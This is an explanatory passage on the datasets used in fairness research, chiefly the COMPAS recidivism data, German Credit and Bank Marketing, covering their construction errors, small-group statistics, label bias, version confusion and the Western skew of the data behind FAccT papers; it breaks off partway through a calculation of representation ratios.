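COMPAS is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called Equivant. Most people who enter the Broward jail answer the COMPAS questionnaire, which has more than 130 questions, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. One score predicts recidivism, meaning a new offence. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the journalists built the dataset. They obtained scores for 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 who were scored at the pretrial stage. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, up to April 1, 2016, and added jail records from the sheriff's office and prison records from the state. They matched scores to criminal records by first name, last name and date of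 birth, which clerks sometimes enter wrongly. They checked 400 random cases and found an error rate of 3.75%. At that rate, about 270 rows of the main two-year file would link a score to the wrong criminal record.

| Stage | People left | Whom the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a score from 2013 or 2014 | 18,610 | |
| Pretrial scores only | 11,757 | People with scores from parole, probation or other stages |
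| Trimmed file | 10,331 | 1,426 people whom ProPublica dropped when cleaning the data |
| Two-year file | 7,214 | Nearly all are people without a new arrest and with less than two years of follow-up |
| Filtered file | 6,172 | People without a reliable match between score and criminal case |

The last step drops people whose score came more than 30 days before or after the arrest or charge, since the score has then probably been matched to the wrong case. It also drops people for whom ProPublica found no case, and two people with ordinary traffic offences. Responsibly's *Demo*, a guide to a Python toolkit for auditing models, repeats these rules from ProPublica's code. Just over half of the 11,757 pretrial defendants remain.

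The filter affects some groups more than others. The counts for the two-year file come from the documentation of Aequitas, another toolkit for checking models for bias, and the counts for the filtered file come from Responsibly.

| Race in the file | Two-year file | Filtered file | Share of filtered file | Lost in filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,696 | 3,175 | 51.4% | 14% |
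| Caucasian | 2,454 | 2,103 | 34.1% | 14% |
| Hispanic | 637 | 509 | 8.2% | 20% |
| Other | 377 | 343 | 5.6% | 9% |
| Asian | 32 | 31 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Native American | 18 | 11 | 0.2% | 39% |

The filter removed seven of the 18 Native American defendants, which could be chance. It also removed 128 Hispanic defendants, compared with about 92 expected at the overall rate of 14%, and that difference probably isn't chance. Matching by name may be part of the cause, since clerks can enter a double surname in several ways, but this is a guess.

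The race categories are also rough. They come from the sheriff's office and treat Hispanic as a race, whereas the Census Bureau asks about Hispanic origin separately. A defendant who is both Black and Hispanic is therefore recorded as only one of the two. Bao, Zhou and colleagues note in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that the data has no category for Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders. They also cite a study of criminal-justice records in which officers recorded race consistently only for people they designated as Black.

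### A mistake in the two-year file

ProPublica cut the dataset from 10,331 people to 7,214, intending to keep only those with two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the score dates and found that the rule worked for only some of the people.

The code kept anyone with a new arrest within two years of their score and removed anyone who had no new arrest and less than two years of follow-up. The criminal records stop on April 1, 2016, so people who received scores after April 1, 2014 stayed in the file only if police arrested them again. All 998 such people in the file have a new arrest. Barenstein removed them and recalculated the main results, counting anyone with a medium or high score as "flagged".

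| | ProPublica's two-year file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| New arrest within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| New arrest, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| New arrest, White defendants | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 61% | 52% |
| The same, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| The same, White defendants | 59% | 49% |

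The correction does not change ProPublica's best-known finding. Among people without a new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants. These false positive rates are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the mistake added no such people to the data.

The correction matters more for Northpointe's defence. *The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) explains that the company preferred a different metric, positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have a new arrest. In ProPublica's file, this share is 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, which Northpointe regarded as equal treatment. The corrected shares are lower and slightly further apart, and nearly half of the people COMPAS flagged had no new arrest.

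The later filters do not remove the mistake. In the filtered file, 2,809 of 6,172 people (45.5%) have a new arrest, so a model trained on it will probably overestimate everyone's risk. If the score date is a feature, the model can also learn that everyone scored after April 1, 2014 has a new arrest, an artefact of the file that would be useless for prediction in a real court.

### What publications do with the race column

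Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 of 69 publications handled race. The 59 used eight strategies: 38 publications discarded some groups, 20 merged groups and one kept the full data. Fifty-three ended with only two groups. Five others kept at least three, but none of these five kept Asian or Native American defendants as a separate group. Few publications described what they had done, and fewer gave a reason.

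The effect is easiest to see with a single record, such as that of a Native American defendant whom COMPAS wrongly marked as a risk. The two-year file has eight Native American defendants with no new arrest, and COMPAS had flagged three of them.

- The standard filters may already remove the record, as they do for two of the eight.
- The commonest strategy keeps only African-American and Caucasian defendants. It deletes this record along with 893 others from the filtered file, 14% of the people in it. The error then counts towards no group's error rate.
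- A merging strategy might divide people into "African-American" and "Other". The record stays, but its group now consists mostly of White defendants. In the two-year file, COMPAS flagged 477 of the 2,168 people in this merged group without a new arrest, or 22.0%. If it had wrongly flagged all eight Native American defendants instead of three, the rate would be 22.2%.
- In the one publication that kept the full data, the record counts as one of three errors among eight people.

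Merging seems gentler than deleting because no row disappears, but anyone who reads the results learns equally little about Native American defendants.

Researchers have practical reasons for using two groups. In *FairRF*, for instance, d'Alosio and colleagues debias a model partly by flipping the protected attribute in a random share of the training rows, replacing each value x with 1 − x. This swaps 0 and 1, but it has no obvious meaning for a column with six races.

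Another reason is that small groups can dominate the usual metrics, which compare the highest rate with the lowest. Among people with a new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 72% of Black defendants and 52% of White defendants, a gap of 20 points in true positive rates. Across all six groups, the gap is 58 points, because the rate is 32% for "Other" and 90% for Native American defendants. The 90% is based on only ten people, nine of whom COMPAS had flagged. If it had flagged eight, the gap would be ten points smaller.

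### How much eight people can tell

A confidence interval makes the problem of small groups precise. It gives a range of rates that are compatible with the data, and a 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The usual textbook formula works badly for very small groups, so the example below uses the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of people and z = 1.96, then

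centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

For Native American defendants without a new arrest, n is 8 and p is 3/8 = 0.375. The centre is (0.375 + 0.240)/1.480 = 0.416 and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.0293 + 0.0150)/1.480 = 0.279, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from 14% to 69%. For African-American defendants, n is 1,795 and p is 805/1,795 = 0.448. The centre is almost equal to p, the half-width is 0.023, and the interval runs from 43% to 47%.

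The same calculation for every group, using the counts from Aequitas, gives:

| Group | People without a new arrest | Flagged by COMPAS | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 1,795 | 805 | 44.8% | 42.6% to 47.2% |
| Caucasian | 1,488 | 349 | 23.5% | 21.4% to 25.7% |
| Hispanic | 405 | 87 | 21.5% | 17.8% to 25.7% |
| Other | 244 | 36 | 14.8% | 10.9% to 19.7% |
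| Asian | 23 | 2 | 8.7% | 2.4% to 26.8% |
| Native American | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 13.7% to 69.4% |

The interval for Native American defendants includes the rates for both Black and White defendants, so we can't tell from the data which group's rate theirs is closer to. Printing 37.5% in a results table without the interval would mislead readers.

Small size is a weaker reason for deleting the row from the table. The Asian group is also tiny, but the whole interval for its false positive rate lies below the interval for Black defendants, so 23 people are enough to conclude that the rate in this file is lower for Asian defendants. Whether a group is too small depends on the size of the difference being measured.

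The interval for Hispanic defendants is only eight points wide, so they are not a small group in this sense, yet every study that keeps only African-American and Caucasian defendants drops them. Hamilton reanalysed the Broward data with a focus on Hispanic defendants because the debate after ProPublica's article had largely ignored them. Among people with a new arrest, COMPAS had given a low score to 56% of Hispanic defendants, compared with 48% of White and 28% of Black defendants.

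Software can also make it easy to lose groups this way. Aequitas has an option to hide groups below a chosen share of the data. According to its COMPAS example, a 5% cut-off leaves two of the six race groups. But by the example's counts, Hispanic defendants are 8.8% of the file and "Other" 5.2%, so four groups should remain.

Simson and colleagues acknowledge that results for small groups can be unstable and that this has no easy fix. They propose that researchers report uncertainty for each group, such as a confidence interval, instead of removing people from the data. They also want publications to state whether a method works with more than two groups, since many present it for two "for notational convenience" and leave the harder case to the reader.

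In a 2016 regression, ProPublica estimated how much race raised the odds of a medium or high score, after accounting for age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests. It kept all six groups, compared the other five with White defendants and printed a standard error for each comparison. Converted into odds ratios, the estimates are 1.6 for Black defendants (95% interval 1.4 to 1.8) and 4 for Native American defendants (0.9 to 18). The Native American estimate is too imprecise to establish a disparity, but it is a good reason to look for more data, and a study that deleted those 11 people could not have produced it.

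Getting enough data would be hard, though. Estimating a false positive rate of about 40% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 people without a new arrest. Broward's two-year file has eight, so reaching that number would take about 46 datasets like it. Pooling that many counties would also mix different police forces and courts, and the combined rate might not describe any one county.

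### Re-arrest stands for re-offence

Adding more people to the dataset would not fix the problem with its target column. COMPAS is meant to predict whether someone will commit a new offence, but nobody has a record of all offences. ProPublica used arrests instead, counting a new offence when it led to a jail booking within two years and excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. This measure misses offences that the police never discover.

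This would be fairly harmless if police detected the same share of offences everywhere. In an invented example where they don't, two groups of 100 people reoffend equally often, but more police patrol the district where group A lives. The model flags exactly those people who will commit a new offence.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit a new offence | 40 | 40 |
| People whom the model flags | 40 | 40 |
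| People whom police arrest | 30 | 20 |
| People without a new arrest | 70 | 80 |
| Flagged people without a new arrest | 10 | 20 |
| False positive rate against arrests | 14% | 25% |

The perfect model seems to treat group B unfairly when its predictions are measured against arrests. To equalize the false positive rates, a debiasing method would have to wrongly flag more people in group A or stop flagging some people in group B who do reoffend. This would improve the fairness metric but make the predictions less accurate and less equal. In real data, the distortion could favor either group, and its size is unknown because the data don't include true offences.

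Bao and colleagues argue that these errors are likely to differ by race because policing differs between neighbourhoods. Counting only violent crimes, which some researchers consider a less biased measure, doesn't remove the problem, because arrest rates for violent offences also vary with race and with details of the offence. Asking people about their own offences improves the measurement, but the COMPAS dataset doesn't include self-reports.

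The features have the same problem as the target. One of the main inputs is the number of earlier arrests. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that she learned hardly anything from seeing three past arrests on a Black man's record there, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, but that three arrests were a bad sign for a White man.

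The two-year target also does not match the bail decision, because a judge needs to know about the period before trial and the target includes arrests long after a case has closed. Police can arrest only people who are free, and Fabris and colleagues note that the dataset has no clear record of who stayed in jail before trial. This makes it hard to estimate what would have happened if the court had released someone it detained.

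### The case against using COMPAS as a benchmark

Researchers usually test debiasing methods on COMPAS to show that the methods work on a real problem. Bao and colleagues reject two assumptions behind this practice, that the dataset has right answers to test against and that a better result on it would mean fairer treatment in court.

Errors in the target, the race column and the criminal histories undermine the use of COMPAS as a benchmark for comparing methods. Methods for correcting noisy labels need an estimate of how large the errors are and which groups they affect, and there is no reliable record of offences from which to make that estimate. A method that does better on COMPAS may only be better at reproducing the county's arrest patterns.

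The second assumption fails because most jurisdictions leave the final decision to the judge, although in Kentucky some low-risk defendants automatically go free. Many judges ignore the recommendations, and some studies suggest they do so more often for Black defendants. Jurisdictions also choose their own cut-offs. According to one study that Bao and colleagues cite, the predicted chance of a new arrest for a "high-risk" person ranges from 10% to 42% across risk tools. The guidelines for another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, rule out using it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, did so anyway for people with the highest score. Equalizing error rates in the predictions therefore does not guarantee fair decisions about who is jailed.

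Their remaining objection is that when a researcher equalizes error rates on COMPAS, readers may take the result as advice on how to reform bail, even if the researcher meant it as an exercise. The work also assumes that courts should predict new arrests at all, though the researcher may have no view on that.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) takes the usual approach of acknowledging these problems but still reporting results on COMPAS, because its method improves on an earlier one that was tested there. It presents the results only as a technical comparison. This is reasonable if the claim is narrow enough, since two methods can be compared on how well they equalize rates in a table whatever its columns mean. Such a comparison supports no claim about criminal justice.

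Even the narrow claim needs stable results. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained many models on COMPAS and combined them, whereas most papers choose a single model after trying a few random seeds. Each group's error rates varied radically from one model to another. The combined models were as accurate as the best published results, and their gap in false positive rates was only 1.8% to 3%, much smaller than many papers report. This result concerns new models trained on the data, so it does not contradict the 21-point gap that ProPublica found in Northpointe's scores. But if much of the unfairness that researchers correct on COMPAS comes from the choice of one model, a correction method can appear to succeed or fail by luck.

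Fabris and colleagues recommend choosing datasets relevant to the problem at hand, and report that Bao and colleagues suggest well-designed simulations as an alternative. In a simulation, the researcher knows who reoffended and can measure how much biased arrests distort a method, as in the invented table above. The weakness is that the researcher also has to make up how the police behave.

### What Broward can say about other places

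Some of what researchers learned from COMPAS holds everywhere because it is arithmetic. If PPV is the positive predictive value and TPR the true positive rate, then

false positive rate = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The formula shows how ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a TPR of 70% in every group. With base rates of 51% and 39%, as in ProPublica's file, the false positive rates are 49% and 30%. Any tool with the same PPV and TPR in every group would produce such a gap if the base rates differed.

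The size of the gap, and even its direction, does not carry over to other counties. In a county where both groups had a base rate of 39%, the same tool would have a false positive rate of 30% for both. If the base rates were reversed, White defendants would have the higher false positive rate. Base rates depend on how each county's police make arrests and, as Barenstein showed, on how the dataset was prepared.

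Evidence from elsewhere in the United States is mixed. ProPublica summarized earlier studies of other risk tools. One from 2006, covering 532 men in a work-release programme, found a pattern like Broward's: the tool wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of Caucasians. Another examined about 34,000 federal offenders and found higher average scores for Black people, but concluded that bias was not the cause. A 2013 study by Canadian researchers reported that racial disparities in a widely used tool's scores were more consistent in the United States than in Canada. They suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of recidivism. That would fit the label problem, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

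Local choices affect the scores too. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, which Broward did not use. Among defendants with high scores in the county's data, 47.5% of women had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A county that used the women's test might show a different pattern, even with similar defendants.

The dataset supports a fairly firm conclusion that, in Broward in 2013 and 2014, COMPAS flagged Black defendants without a new arrest nearly twice as often as White defendants without one. That is a good reason to request and check the local records in another American county. It gives less reason to expect the same pattern in another country, where the tool, the legal definition of an offence, the detention rules and the relevant groups may all be different. Rankings of debiasing methods generalize even less well. They can change between American states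 that share a questionnaire, and the meaning of the columns would also change between two court systems.

Repeating the study elsewhere also depends on the law. ProPublica could compile the data partly because Florida makes its records public, and places that keep court and jail records closed are likely to stay missing from research. Public records also reduce the privacy of defendants, who did not supply the data themselves. Fabris and colleagues warn that the released files include obvious identifiers next to race and criminal history, which makes it trivial to identify people.

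The other criminal-justice datasets that fairness researchers use add little geographic range. New York's stop-and-frisk data records people stopped by the city's police. The Strategic Subject List contains risk scores that Chicago's police assigned to individuals. Communities and Crime, used in 26 of the articles that Fabris and colleagues surveyed, describes American communities rather than individuals, and its target is the local crime rate. The survey also lists data from Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Dallas. Adding some of these to COMPAS lets a researcher test a method on more cities and different questions, but still only on American police records.

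## German Credit and Bank Marketing: European data with unclear versions

German Credit and Bank Marketing are the two most used fairness datasets from outside the United States, and each describes the customers of a single bank. They add little to the American data. Neither is a national sample, and researchers use each name for several different files, so readers often can't tell which people a result describes.

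### Who is in the two datasets

Fabris and colleagues traced German Credit to a regional bank, most likely Hypo Bank, whose employee Walter Häußler used the data in the late 1970s for his doctoral thesis. The data includes only people who received loans after a clerk judged them creditworthy. Because it excludes rejected applicants, nobody can use it to detect whether clerks refused foreign workers more often than Germans with similar finances. The bank could hardly have avoided this problem, since a representative sample would have required it to lend to anyone who asked. The selection matters less for a model used only to check loans that a clerk has already approved.

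The sample's share of bad credits is also artificial. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the entry for a corrected release of the same data, describes them as "heavily oversampled". They make up 300 of the 1,000 rows. Oversampling gives a model enough examples of both outcomes but also affects fairness metrics.

A demographic parity difference measured on German Credit depends partly on how someone drew the sample 50 years ago. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model approves 80% of good credits and 20% of bad ones in both groups. Bad credits are 20% of group A's rows and 40% of group B's, so the model approves 68% of group A and 56% of group B, a demographic parity difference of 12 points. If the sample included bad credits at ten times the rate of good ones, they would make up only about 2.4% of group A and 6.3% of group B among all the bank's borrowers.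 The same model would then approve 78.5% of group A and 76.3% of group B, a gap of just over two points. True and false positive rates would not change, as long as the selection was random within each outcome.

Bank Marketing covers telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell term deposits, which are savings that earn interest over a fixed period. The target is whether the client bought one. Each row describes the client, including age and job, and the call, including its length. Some versions also have economic figures such as Euribor, the interest rate at which European banks lend to one another.

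German Credit and Bank Marketing leave out everyone who banked elsewhere or had no account, so they support weaker conclusions about Germany and Portugal than Adult does about the United States.

### Errors in the German Credit code table

German Credit stores most answers as codes, and the table explaining them that came with the data was wrong in several places. The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019, 25 years after UCI released the data.

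One error in the old table was that it swapped the two codes in the column for foreign workers. With the codes swapped, more than 95% of the borrowers appear to be foreign workers, which would be very odd for a regional German bank. The true share is under 5%.

The swap does not affect a model, which receives the same numbers either way, as Fabris and colleagues point out, but it matters a great deal for interpreting the results. If a study finds that its model approves foreign workers ten percentage points more often than other people, foreign workers are actually approved less often. A researcher who drops the tiny "German" group as too small to analyse has actually dropped the foreign workers. Even with the correct labels, the dataset has fewer than 50 foreign workers, so a study that keeps 30% of the rows for testing would on average test on fewer than 15 of them.

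Some copies of the data make the error harder to find. The copy on OpenML (2014), a public repository of machine learning datasets, replaces the codes with words, which puts the mistake in the data itself. It has "yes" for the code that the old table gave to foreign workers. Users of this copy don't need a code table, so a corrected one is unlikely to help them.

The more serious error for fairness research concerns sex. German Credit combines sex and marital status in one column with four codes. According to the old table, each code covered people of one sex only, so researchers thought they could extract sex from it. The corrected meanings, with the shares that Fabris and colleagues report converted into numbers of people, are:

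| Code | Meaning | People | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated men | 50 | Men |
| 2 | Single men, and women who are married, divorced or separated | 310 | Unknown |
| 3 | Married or widowed men | 548 | Men |
| 4 | Single women | 92 | Women |

The number of women could be anywhere from 92 to 402. This range excludes widows, because the code table does not list them in any female category.

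Knowing the number of women would not solve the problem either. Suppose 200 of the 310 people with code 2 were women, and a model refused loans to 100 of the 310. If all 100 were women, the model approved half of the women with this code. If all 100 were men, it approved every woman and only ten of the 110 men. The data fits both cases, so it can't show which sex the model favours. German Credit therefore has an attribute gap for sex, which the old documentation hid. Age has its own column, in years, so researchers can still compare age groups.

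A 2024 review by Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 publications using German Credit reported extracting sex or gender from it. The review covers work up to June 2021, so some of the ten may have appeared before the correction. But Fabris and colleagues list eight papers dated 2020 or 2021 that still used sex as a protected attribute. They regard any such result as "noisy at best" and advise against using the feature at all.

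### The corrected release

Grömping made the corrections without collecting new data, using a version of the same table that the University of Munich (LMU) had published in 2010 and several other German-language sources. UCI added the corrected dataset in November 2019 as South German Credit, with the 1,000 rows in one file, a new code table, and an R script that reads the data. The entry has a permanent identifier (DOI) for citation and a licence that allows reuse with credit.

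The new release corrects the documentation, but sex still can't be recovered from the data. The real loan amounts are also missing, because they were replaced using an unknown mathematical transformation that preserves their order. Fabris and colleagues recommend the corrected version for work on explaining model decisions, where wrong labels would make the explanations meaningless.

Grömping's correction has not removed the confusion over versions, partly because the old entry is still online. That entry, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, already offered two files, one with the original codes and a numeric version that the University of Strathclyde edited for algorithms that can't handle categories. The correction now has two entries as well. *South German Credit Data*, the documentation for a copy in the R language, cites a second UCI entry from 2020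 with its own DOI. According to R Documentation's *german {rchallenge}*, another R package includes Grömping's corrections, but its dataset is called simply "german". A paper that says only that it used "the German data in R" could have used either the right codes or the wrong ones.

At least one large study from 2025 uses the corrected release. Simson and colleagues (2025) included South German Credit in their comparison of seven debiasing methods, along with three older versions of the same table. It's hard to say how common this is, because a count by dataset name, such as the one in the mapping study described earlier, doesn't show which file each study loaded. Readers of the 2026 papers that use German Credit can identify the version only if the researchers name the file or publish their code. There is no good evidence that the corrected release has replaced the old one.

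### Four files called Bank Marketing

Bank Marketing has no known error comparable to the one in German Credit's sex column. Its main problem is that the name covers four files, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page lists together:

| File | Rows | Columns besides the target | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank-additional-full.csv | 41,188 | 20 | All calls, in date order |
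| bank-additional.csv | 4,119 | 20 | A random 10% of the file above |
| bank-full.csv | 45,211 | 16 | All calls, in an older version with fewer columns |
| bank.csv | 4,521 | 16 | A 10% sample of the older version |

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's current page for Bank Marketing describes both large files as containing "all examples", but one has 4,023 more rows than the other. The summary at the top of the page lists 45,211 rows and 16 features, which is true of only one file. The page also lists 17 inputs for the older version, apparently because it counts the target as an input.

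Sources even give different dates for the calls. UCI dates them to between May 2008 and November 2010. Simson and colleagues (2024) put them in the "late 2010s", and the *Bank Marketing Data Dictionary*, a handout for a university course, gives 2008 to 2014. The dates matter because 2008 to 2010 were years of financial crisis, when interest rates fell sharply and people had unusual reasons to lock up their savings or to avoid doing so. A reader who assumes the calls took place ten years later would misjudge how far the results apply to clients today.

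The handout also shows how new versions arise. For an assignment, the course combines features from UCI's files into another dataset, which is reasonable for teaching. But if a student later publishes a result on "the Bank Marketing dataset", readers will have to consider a fifth file as its possible source.

### Nine papers and seven combinations

Simson and colleagues (2024) examined nine papers that used Bank Marketing and recorded which file the researchers used, which attribute they treated as protected, and how they divided people into groups.

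The papers used two of the four files, bank-full and bank-additional-full. Most treated age as the protected attribute, while others chose job or marital status, and one used both age and job. The review counted three ways of splitting age into two groups, after merging two that differed only for people aged exactly 60. One of the three puts people from 25 to 59 in one group and everyone else in the other. One paper did not explain its grouping, so the review assumed it used the most common one.

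The nine papers used seven different combinations. This count is conservative because it leaves out other choices, such as which columns the model receives.

The age grouping alone can determine whether a model looks fair. In this invented example, a model predicts which clients will buy a deposit:

| Age | Clients | Positive predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 25 to 59 | 800 | 160 | 20% |
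| 60 and over | 100 | 10 | 10% |

- If the researchers compare people from 25 to 59 with everyone else, both groups have a share of 20% and the demographic parity difference is zero.
- If they compare people under 25 with everyone else, the shares are 30% and 18.9%, a gap of 11 points in favour of the young.
- If they compare people of 60 and over with everyone else, the shares are 10% and 21.1%, a gap of 11 points against the old.

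The model, clients and predictions are the same for every age grouping. The grouping with a gap of zero combines the people who do best with those who do worst, so their differences cancel out. An abstract based on that grouping could accurately report "no disparity by age on Bank Marketing", but this would be badly misleading for a client of 70.

### The experiment with 13 models

Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven combinations to see how much such choices matter. Twelve were the default models in AutoGluon, a tool that trains and tunes models automatically, and the last was a logistic regression. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

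They scored each model on predictive performance and fairness. For predictive performance they used the F1 score, which combines the positive predictive value (precision) with the true positive rate (recall) and is low if either one is low. For fairness they used the version of the equalized odds difference described earlier, which compares only true positive rates. They then ranked the models within each combination, once by each score, and checked whether the rankings agreed between combinations.

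The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's places in two rankings and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Two identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average across pairs of combinations was 0.747 for F1 score and 0.04 for fairness. With 13 models, 0.747 means a model typically moves under three places between rankings, and 0.04 means it typically moves about five. In one run, the second-fairest model in one combination was the second-least fair in another.

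Suppose an analyst at another bank wants a fair model and looks for one in a paper that used Bank Marketing.

1. The paper ranks the 13 models by their gap in true positive rates and recommends the one in first place.
2. The analyst's data differs from the paper's about as much as one combination differs from another, for instance in its columns and age groups.
3. The best simple estimate of the model's place in the analyst's own ranking is 7 + ρ × (1 − 7), where 7 is the middle place. For fairness this is 6.8, so the recommended model is expected to land in the middle.
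4. If the two rankings are unrelated, the model has a 1 in 13 chance (8%) of being the fairest on the analyst's data, the same as a model picked out of a hat. It has a 46% chance of being among the six least fair.

The paper is much more useful to an analyst who wants the best predictions. The same estimate for F1 score gives a place of 2.5, so the paper's best predictor will probably be among the best on the analyst's data too.

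The best and worst models in each combination differed in fairness by about 0.10 on average, so the paper would have reported a real difference between its winner and the other models on its own data. This could also mislead the analyst, who could not tell from the paper's results that the order would change.

Careless processing may not explain all of this disagreement, because the seven combinations include different protected attributes. A model that treats age groups equally won't necessarily treat married and single people equally, so some disagreement is legitimate. The average of 0.04 doesn't separate that from disagreement over files and age cut-offs.

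The other is noise. Simson and colleagues found that rankings by demographic parity were also unstable, but less so. They attribute this to demographic parity using everyone in the test data, while the true positive rate uses only the people who bought a deposit. Suppose a group has 1,000 clients, of whom 100 buy. A true positive rate of 60% then has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points, while a positive prediction rate of 10% has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.9 points. When the fairest and least fair of 13 models are about ten points apart, an error of five points can reorder many of them. Averaging over ten splits reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

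The analyst gets an unreliable recommendation whichever reason applies. The fairness rankings were also unstable when Simson and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different metric and with algorithms made mostly for fairness instead of ordinary models.

### What researchers need to report

These problems affect representation as well as reproducibility. A group reported as "women in German Credit" probably contains single men, and one reported as "older clients in Bank Marketing" may include 20-year-olds. Readers can't tell whom a finding covers from the dataset's name alone. They also need to know which rows the researchers used and how they assigned people to groups.

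Variants can also make the field look more international than it is. FairGround, the corpus that Simson and colleagues released in 2025, treats each variant as a separate dataset, which makes clear which file a study used. But as a result, its count of datasets by country includes four from Germany, all versions of the same 1,000 loans from one bank, and six from Portugal, four of which are the Bank Marketing files from another bank.

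Simson and colleagues (2024) ask papers to state which version of a dataset they used, how they processed it, what they predicted, from which features, and which attributes they treated as protected. To let a reader work out who is represented, a paper also needs to give the size of each group after processing. For Bank Marketing, the minimum might look like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
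| File and source | bank-full.csv from UCI, with the download date |
| Rows left out, and why | None, so 45,211 remain |
| Target | Whether the client bought a term deposit |
| Features | All other columns except age |
| Protected attribute and groups | Age, comparing 25 to 59 with everyone else |
| Size of each group | Number of rows and of buyers in each |

This would take a few lines in an appendix. A link to the UCI page is not enough, because the page leads to four files. Simson and colleagues also recommend publishing the code, including the data preparation code, even if the prepared data is available, because it can be hard to work out later where a prepared file came from.

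Many papers fall well short of this. For 41 of the 262 experiments in the 2024 review (16%), the paper did not give enough information to identify the target, and for 23 (9%) it did not identify the protected attributes. For half of the experiments, readers had to guess the features or could not reconstruct them. Source code was available for 108 of 280 dataset uses (39%). These figures come from papers up to mid-2021. The review's later check on 2023 papers covered which datasets and attributes researchers used, but not how well they documented them.

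Good documentation helps readers identify mistakes, even when it doesn't prevent them. The ten publications reported extracting sex from German Credit, although the data doesn't allow this. Because they reported it, a reader who knows the corrected code table can set aside their unreliable results for women and men and keep any results for age.

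## How the geographic gap has been measured

Even a paper that names its file and its groups precisely may describe people from only one country. Researchers have measured this geographic gap by recording where the people in the data used by a conference's papers live, and by listing the field's available datasets and recording which country each one describes. The American share ranges from about half to nearly all, depending mostly on what the researchers counted.

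### Whose data FAccT papers use

*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the field's main conference. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The term comes from psychology, where a 2010 review found that 96% of research participants came from these societies, which have 12% of the world's people.

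"WEIRD FAccTs" began with all 416 papers published at the FAccT conference from 2018 to 2022 and found that 226 used a dataset. It then excluded papers whose data did not describe people, such as images of handwritten digits, and papers that did not give the number of participants or their country. Of the 42 dataset owners contacted for missing details, 19 replied, but the country stayed unknown for nine of those datasets. This left 128 papers, 31% of the total.

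A paper counts as exclusively Western if all its participants live in Western countries. The list of Western countries follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington and includes every member of the European Union. It excludes Japan and South Korea, although both are rich and democratic. For comparison, Septiandri and colleagues recalculated the figures from an earlier study of CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers.

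| Participants | FAccT, 2018 to 2022 | CHI, 2016 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Only from Western countries | 108 (84%) | 817 (76%) |
| Only from non-Western countries | 9 (7%) | 197 (18%) |
| From both | 11 (9%) | 62 (6%) |
| Papers | 128 | 1,076 |

In 63% of the FAccT papers, all participants were from the United States. The original CHI study reported a Western share of 73% because it counted participant samples, and one paper can have samples from several countries.

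The 84% may be slightly too high. Some of the papers that dropped out use face photo datasets, such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, that include people from many countries but don't list the countries. Most of these papers would probably have counted as mixed.

With only 128 FAccT papers, the eight-point difference in the first row is not much larger than chance could produce. The difference in the second row is clearer, and a likely reason is that FAccT researchers reuse data more. Of the 128 papers, 90 used only ready-made datasets. Adult appeared in 23 papers, COMPAS in 21 and German Credit in 13. At CHI, 81% of papers studied people from the country where the researchers worked, so a researcher in India would usually study Indian participants.

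The FAccT data supports this explanation only weakly. *WEIRD FAccTs* states in its abstract that only researchers who collected their own data made the conference less American. But Septiandri and colleagues also compared the 35 papers that relied on new data with the 90 that relied on ready-made data. The new data was only slightly less Western, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

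Richer countries tended to be more over-represented at both conferences, with a rank correlation of 0.35 at FAccT and 0.50 at CHI. FAccT may not be the less skewed conference, though, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the countries. The United States could lose half of its participants and still come first, so the correlation is a poor measure of how far one country dominates.

### Share of papers and share of population

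A raw count of papers makes large countries look well covered. Septiandri and colleagues therefore divide each country's share of the research by its share of the world's people:

ratio = (papers with participants from the country / total for all countries) ÷ (country's population / world population).

A ratio of 1 means that a country appears as often as its population would suggest. For the United Kingdom, the calculation is:

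1. Twelve papers have British participants. The total for all countries is 228, which is more than 128 because a paper with participants from three countries counts three times. The British share is 12/228 = 5.26%.
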